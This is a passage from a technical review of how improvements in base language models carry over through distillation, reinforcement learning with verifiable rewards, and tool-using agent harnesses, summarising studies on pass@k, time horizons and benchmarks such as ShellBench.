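The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to transfer the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. According to *AraReasoner* (2025), these include four based on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest of the four reportedly outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as that distilled model.

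The small model could instead learn from its own attempts at the problems, through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared this with distillation on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, and the distilled version did better. A plausible reason is that a small model rarely finds good solutions to hard problems by itself, whereas distillation supplies them.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. That is reasonable for someone who can use R1's outputs for free, but it doesn't show that distillation needs less compute in total. The comparison also involves only one strong model, so it shows that distillation can produce a high level of performance, but not how much the small model improves as the strong model improves. Measuring that would require distilling several generations of strong models into the same small one.

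### How soon frontier gains reach open models

People who want to fine-tune a model themselves need its weights, which the developers of the strongest models keep private. The wait for an open-weight model to catch up therefore delays any gain from fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the ECI. Its earlier estimate was three months, but scores change between editions of the index, so the difference is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

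Other measures give a similar or longer lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the analyst yaroslavvb, compares models on the Artificial Analysis index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for cyber capabilities and for a visual test in which models reason about photos of partly built IKEA furniture.

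| What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, ECI | 4 months on average |
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |

An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points, which would take the frontier about seven months to cover at 14 points a year. The lag is counted from when a closed model first reached the open model's score, but the gap is measured against the best closed model now available, which may have only recently pulled ahead. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4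 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The wait for an equally useful model may be longer than any of these figures. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. The estimates also describe the strongest open models, which can be too large for a small organisation to fine-tune. An organisation that can only afford to train a model with a few billion parameters has to wait until someone releases an equally good model of that size or distils a larger model down to it.

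## Does a stronger base model gain more from reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation give the model answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides only problems and a program that checks answers. The model has to find the solutions itself, so it can learn only from problems it already solves sometimes. Better-prepared base models tend to gain more, but a base model's score on a task is a poor guide to how well prepared it is.

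### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

In each training step, the model writes several answers to the same problem, typically 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The training software then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a common formula for the size of the push, called the advantage:

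advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If one answer in 16 is right, it has an advantage of about 3.9, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 are right. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶:

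| Success rate per answer | Groups of 16 that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 100% | 0% |

A base model that never succeeds gets no signal, however long the training runs. With a model that succeeds 5% of the time, more than half the groups give a signal. That is 35 times as many as with a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, though the improvement from 0.1% to 5% would look small on a benchmark.

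A stronger model also runs out of useful training problems sooner. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

### The same training on different models

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after identical training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

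Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers more often checked intermediate results and abandoned approaches that weren't working. After fine-tuning on example solutions that contained these habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen with the same reinforcement learning. Examples that reached wrong answers worked just as well, but filler text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the habits, not from correct examples or longer answers.

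Llama could also acquire the habits from pretraining data. After Gandhi and colleagues trained it further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits, Llama gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen did. A control set, rewritten by the same model but with few of the habits, helped little. Since pretraining uses trillions of tokens, a tiny share of the data can apparently determine how much a model gains later. But the experiment covered only one game and two small models, and other tasks may need other habits.

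*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study of the whole training sequence, found that the model needed some exposure to a type of problem during pretraining before it could generalise to it. With the same total compute, adding a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

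The base model also affects how training changes performance on tasks outside the training subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse.

### When random rewards work

A higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't always mean that the model learned from the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward rules, some of them deliberately useless, and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

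| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But on Llama and OLMo models, rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong ones had little effect or lowered the score. The OLMo models improved substantially only when training rewarded correct answers.

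Shao and colleagues link the difference to a habit from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training, even with useless rewards, the share with code was at least about 90%. The increase in code use can't explain the whole improvement. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a 90% share would have raised the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%, a gain of 8 points, but the actual gain was 21.

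Random rewards shouldn't favour any kind of answer on average. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a training rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can amplify behaviour that was already common, even when rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

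Another possibility is that Qwen had memorised some of the test problems, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argue. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. AIME has only 30 questions a year, though, so small differences in score mean little.

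Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one can raise its score. A fair comparison of how much two base models gain therefore requires finding a good prompt for each one first. Otherwise the model with the worse prompt will seem to benefit more from training.

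### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

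Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

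Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one answer with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls:

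| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success rate per attempt | 30% | 80% |
| Problem B, success rate per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training made the model much better on a single attempt, but it no longer finds a solution that it used to find about once in 50 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods add no new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model past its base model's limit.

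Studies from 2026 found that pass@k can rise or fall during training. It fell in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, and later in training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It rose for a small model followed through training in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026). Cheng and colleagues saw it fall on most mathematics tests but rise on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solves.

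| Source | Model and test | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two hard mathematics tests | 37.3% to 37.7% | 75.2% to 70.6% (k = 256) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9% (k = 256) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, BoxNet | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34.0% to 51.0% (k = 1,024) |

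The first drop may be as small as one problem, since the two scores match 20 and 19 problems solved on a 30-problem test. *What Broke & Why* and Bangera and Gupta also both conclude that training only made existing abilities more reliable, even though they saw pass@k change in opposite directions. If a rise and a fall both support that conclusion, pass@k is a weak test of it.

Chen and colleagues explain why pass@k tends to fall even if the model is learning something new. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. If that is its true success rate, its pass@256 on the problem is already practically 100%, so more training on the problem can't raise it. But the training still makes the model favor the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. Most of the updates in a normal run go to such problems.

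The researchers also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chance could account for some of the new successes, because a model with a 0.1% success rate fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. More convincing evidence comes from a second experiment, in which training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With no right answers to reinforce, this training could only make the observed wrong answers less likely. It needs a rule that penalises failures directly, because the group comparison described earlier gives no signal when every attempt fails.

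### Longer training and nearly impossible problems

Longer training provides some of the strongest evidence for new abilities. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the work found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base on graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours:

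| Task | Attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard graphs | 1 | 14.0% | 100% |
| Standard graphs | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Graphs with 20 points | 1 | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Graphs with 20 points | 4 | 0.1% | 98.0% |

On standard graphs, the base model catches up with the model trained by reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On the larger graphs, the base model's 0.1% success rate in four attempts means roughly one success in several thousand tries. It could solve them in principle, but a user who saw the success rate rise to 88% would reasonably call that a new ability.

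Small improvements in the reliability of each step can produce a change this large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. If each step is right 70% of the time, a 40-step solution succeeds about once in 1.6 million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 68. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore make a problem solvable in practice for the first time.

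Cheng and colleagues compared the approaches used in 16 answers per question from the Qwen base model and 16 from its trained version. The trained model used fewer distinct approaches per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16. Those approaches may not be new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. In their theoretical model, training can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses each strategy it already has.

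Pass@k can't settle the dispute because it can't distinguish an ability the model lacks from one it shows very rarely. Yue and colleagues themselves note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Pass@k is still useful for showing how much someone with a reliable checker could get from a model by sampling many times. Without such a checker, a user can't pick out the one right answer in 256, so pass@1 is a better guide.

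Short reinforcement learning runs on ordinary mathematics problems seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable. Longer runs, and tasks that the base model almost never solves, can produce abilities that are new for practical purposes. Even without new abilities, there is still much room for improvement. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with all of them the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

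According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training is riskiest on problems that the base model can solve only through repeated sampling. A small group of answers may not include a correct one, so the model can lose its ability to solve the problem. A stronger base model should lose this ability on fewer problems, since more of its correct solutions are common enough to appear in a small group.

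### Predicting the gains from longer training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the results of reinforcement learning with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of correct answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the limit R approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

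The training method with the higher ceiling may not be the one that improves faster. In this invented example, two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 65% and reaches half its gain at 8,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 25% |
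| 4,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 64,000 | 49% | 60% |

A developer who compared only the scores at 4,000 hours would choose the wrong method for a long run. Fitting the curve to each method's early results can show which method has the higher ceiling in time to choose it.

To test such forecasts, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and its prediction for the rest closely matched the actual scores. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000 hours. Three runs of their method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between methods could be noise.

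These forecasts extrapolate a run only two- or threefold, far less than the forecasts made from the ladder of small models for pretraining. They also predict scores only on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on the AIME competition rose too, but the curve doesn't predict them. Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves on several subjects and found that their reliability varied with the training problems and the subject.

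Some technical choices changed the model's performance ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mainly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling.

The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This suggests that improvements in base models carry through post-training, but the comparison has only two models. They also differ in design, since Scout activates only part of its network for each token, so size may not be the only cause. Khatri and colleagues leave the effects of model size and pretraining compute on these curves for future work.

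### Varying the pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question using chess, which takes little enough compute to allow many complete training runs. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on example lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They rewarded a model only if every move in its solution was right.

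They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Most of the runs stopped well before levelling off, so instead of estimating a ceiling they fitted a straight line:

R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here R_ref is the score at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref, and B is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. (This B is a slope in points, unlike the exponent in Khatri and colleagues' curve.)

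Pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The slope B also grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A better base model therefore started higher and improved faster. For example, if one model starts 10 points ahead and gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while the other gains 4, its lead grows to 14 points after a hundredfold increase.

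The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% with a small budget to 32% with a larger one. A weak model gained more from further pretraining, but once the base was good enough, additional compute was better used for reinforcement learning.

The chess results also partly support both sides of the pass@k dispute. In the larger models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16, and more pretraining often improved pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

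Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster. This is the most direct evidence that gains from pretraining grow during reinforcement learning, whereas in fine-tuning they often shrink when task data are plentiful. However, the evidence comes from small models that saw more of the same kind of data. A frontier model that already solves most of its training problems also has less room to improve unless its developer can find harder ones.

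## How do gains in the model carry over to agents that use tools?

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a long task, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin it. A small improvement in the model can therefore produce a large improvement in the agent, but the size of the gain depends on the length of the task and the harness.

### How small gains compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and every step has to be right, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ:

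| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising a model's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.5% halves its error rate. This adds 5 points to the success rate on 10-step tasks, 24 points on 100-step tasks and less than 1 point on 1,000-step tasks. The same improvement can therefore look small, large or negligible, depending on how long the benchmark's tasks are.

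Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. That number is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of those mistakes does as well as one that makes mistakes in 0.5% of steps and repairs none. Recovery has improved. METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

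### A constant failure rate

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes of human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that can do a day's work half the time can do two days' work only a quarter of the time. If the failure rate halves every few months, the horizons at every success rate double in the same period.

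The 80% horizon has to be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. METR's original suite gives two tests of this:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord's formula fits the older model well but is off by a factor of 3.4 for the newer one, Opus 4.5. It predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks, but the measured rate is 80%, so the model fails about three times as often as predicted.

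In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. Some of the difference may be noise in the slopes of METR's curves.

If horizons double every four months and the failure rate is constant throughout a task, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about six and a half months after they reach 50%. With Opus 4.5's ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon, the gap would be nearly 14 months.

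At higher success rates, the estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's logistic curve, extended from the two measured horizons, gives about 7 seconds. Neither figure is very reliable, because METR considers its data too limited to measure horizons even at 95%.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

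Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates systematically decline as a task goes on. If so, an agent becomes more reliable the further it gets into a task.

Zhao proves that a time-horizon curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In this invented example, the agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but half the tasks are of a kind on which its 50% horizon is 1 hour, and half are of a kind on which it is 16 hours:

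| Task length | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

On average, the agent fails 27% of the time in the first hour but only about 6% of the time per hour between the fourth and the eighth. Yet its failure rate is constant within each task. The rate appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

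Repeating each task helps to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at one two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate falls during a task, the two one-hour tasks are riskier, because the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than the first. If it rises, they are less risky.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the five frontier models in the original release, comparing runs from different batches gave evidence against both a constant and a falling failure rate. A related analysis that Zhao cites supports this. It found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for one run, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

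So the failure rate may rise as a task goes on, contrary to Ord's newer view. But the test assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, and that easy and hard kinds of task are as common among long tasks as among short ones. On the newer version of METR's suite, the result also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao thinks the results could mean that human time is only a rough measure of difficulty, and that settling this would require experiments that vary the length of a single task.

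Either way, an agent tends to repeat its successes and failures on the same task. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling receipts or choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with three attempts at each setting. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of its attempts. The middle column shows what would follow if it had that same chance on every task:

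| Result of three attempts | If all tasks were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 95% | 75.1% |
| Three successes | 24% | 48.8% |

Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, and an agent that has completed a task once is more likely to complete it again. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may come from the grader. When the grading model repeatedly judged 40 unchanged submissions, it gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

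### Forecasting agent scores from general capability

If agents improve because the model improves, a measure of general capability should predict their scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict benchmark scores. Some predict a score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it to a score, much as observational scaling laws do. The paper tests all six on 38 models from a public leaderboard.

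To forecast agents' scores, one study chose a two-step method based on Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers and picking the better one. The study extended the trend in frontier models' ratings to a future date, then used an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into an agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, it forecast that a simple agent would score 54% and the best agents 87% by the start of 2026.

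The best published score in early 2026 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast of 87%. But OpenAI later found faulty tests that would put the benchmark's ceiling near 83.6%, so an agent could hardly have reached 87% without memorising some of the fixes. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

The forecast for simple agents was too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% in late 2025 on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal harness, which gives the model little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from using more computation per question. Newer models may also need less help from a harness to fix bugs.

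### How much depends on the harness

The two forecasts for the same date were 33 points apart, and the difference was how much effort developers put into getting good results from the model. Measured differences between harnesses can be just as large. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with ARC Prize's Standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the first score to compare models from different developers.

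The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many models under the same conditions, got a similar result in 2025 on CORE-Bench, which measures how well agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the project's own harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Comparing the first score with an older model's would have greatly understated what the new model could do.

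In ShellBench, by contrast, the harness made very little difference on average. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs in total. Averaged over the 11 models that ran in all five, harness scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, while model scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Differences between models explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between harnesses explained 0.36%.

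Much of that contrast comes from the choice of models. Adding a very weak model to a comparison makes the choice of model look more important without changing what any harness does. Among the five best models in that group, the model explained 65.6% of the variation and the harness 16.5%. The rest comes from noise and from particular models suiting particular harnesses, which an average over models hides:

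| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.3% | 45.4% | 49.3% | 45.1% | 45.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 37.4% | 41.1% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 42.4% |

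Which of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Sol is the best agent depends on the harness. Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, and Sol comes first in OpenClaw.

The gain from a better model also depends on the harness, and a better model could even make an agent worse. Replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 raises the score by 10.7 points in OpenClaw and 17.4 in Claude Code. Replacing Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 with its Muse Wonder Full raises the score by between 7 and 15 points in four harnesses but lowers it by 4 in Claude Code. That drop is probably more than noise, since scores typically varied by about 2 points between repeated rounds and each figure averages three rounds.

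It isn't clear why Claude Code suits some models poorly, because switching harnesses changed the prompt, tools and software all at once. OpenAI's models made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than they averaged across harnesses, possibly because they were working around tools that didn't suit them.

The ranking of harnesses also depends on the scoring rule. In ShellBench, an attempt usually passes only if it meets every criterion on a list. In one task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mostly because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for that reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

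OpenClaw's foundation led the study, and OpenClaw finished first by only 0.01 points, so the order of the harnesses deserves little weight. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria, but nobody checked whether it favoured its own answers.

Differences in how long the agents work may help explain why the harness matters more on ARC-AGI-3 than on ShellBench. The median ShellBench run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. An agent exploring an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game has to remember what it has already tried, so a harness that manages this memory well can make a much larger difference.

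### Measuring a harness in training compute

Improvements from tools and harnesses are hard to compare when they come from different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting each one into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If success in logits rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

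compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain from the tool / gain from ten times the compute).

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 0.8 logits to an agent's score and a better harness adds 0.4. The better harness then raises the score as much as training with 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, harnesses, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. They ran no new experiments. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

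A harness affects how much of a model's improvement carries over to the agent only if the gain from the harness changes as models improve. In the example, the harness adds 0.4 logits to the old model. If it also adds 0.4 to a new model trained with ten times the compute, the agent improves by the same 0.8 logits as the model. If it adds only 0.1, because the new model can already do most of what the harness was for, the agent improves by 0.5. If the new model can make better use of the harness, the agent improves by more than 0.8.

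### Do the gains last?

The ShellBench results give no sign that the choice of harness matters less for stronger models. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, gains 0.42 logits between its worst harness and its best, and so does GPT-6 Luna, the weakest. Models in between gain from 0.17 to 0.73 logits, with no clear pattern. But these results compare models of different strength at one date, and they compare complete harnesses with each other rather than with no harness.

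MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, includes a bare set-up in which the agent sees only screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of the tasks in this set-up and 73.7% in the OpenClaw harness. GPT-5.4 was the best model in the bare set-up, with 58.4%, but it scored lower than Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw.

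Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from a library of ready-made instructions for common chores. On tasks that matched one of them, OpenClaw with Claude scored 89.4%, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On the other tasks the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than in the bare set-up.

Gains of this kind should persist when the model changes, as long as the tasks stay the same, because the instructions contain knowledge that the model would otherwise have to work out each time. They won't carry over to tasks without written instructions. If a later model can reliably work out the procedure by itself, the instructions will save time but add little to its success rate.

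METR's change of harness affected some models differently from others, which is a further reason not to expect a harness to improve every model by the same amount. A harness has to be tested with each new model to see whether it helps.

### Training small models to choose tools

Developers can also train tool skills into the model itself, and those skills can carry over to tools the model never saw in training. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent finds the right tools among thousands, too many to describe in a single prompt. The model splits a request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. An attempt succeeds only if the final set contains every required tool and no others.

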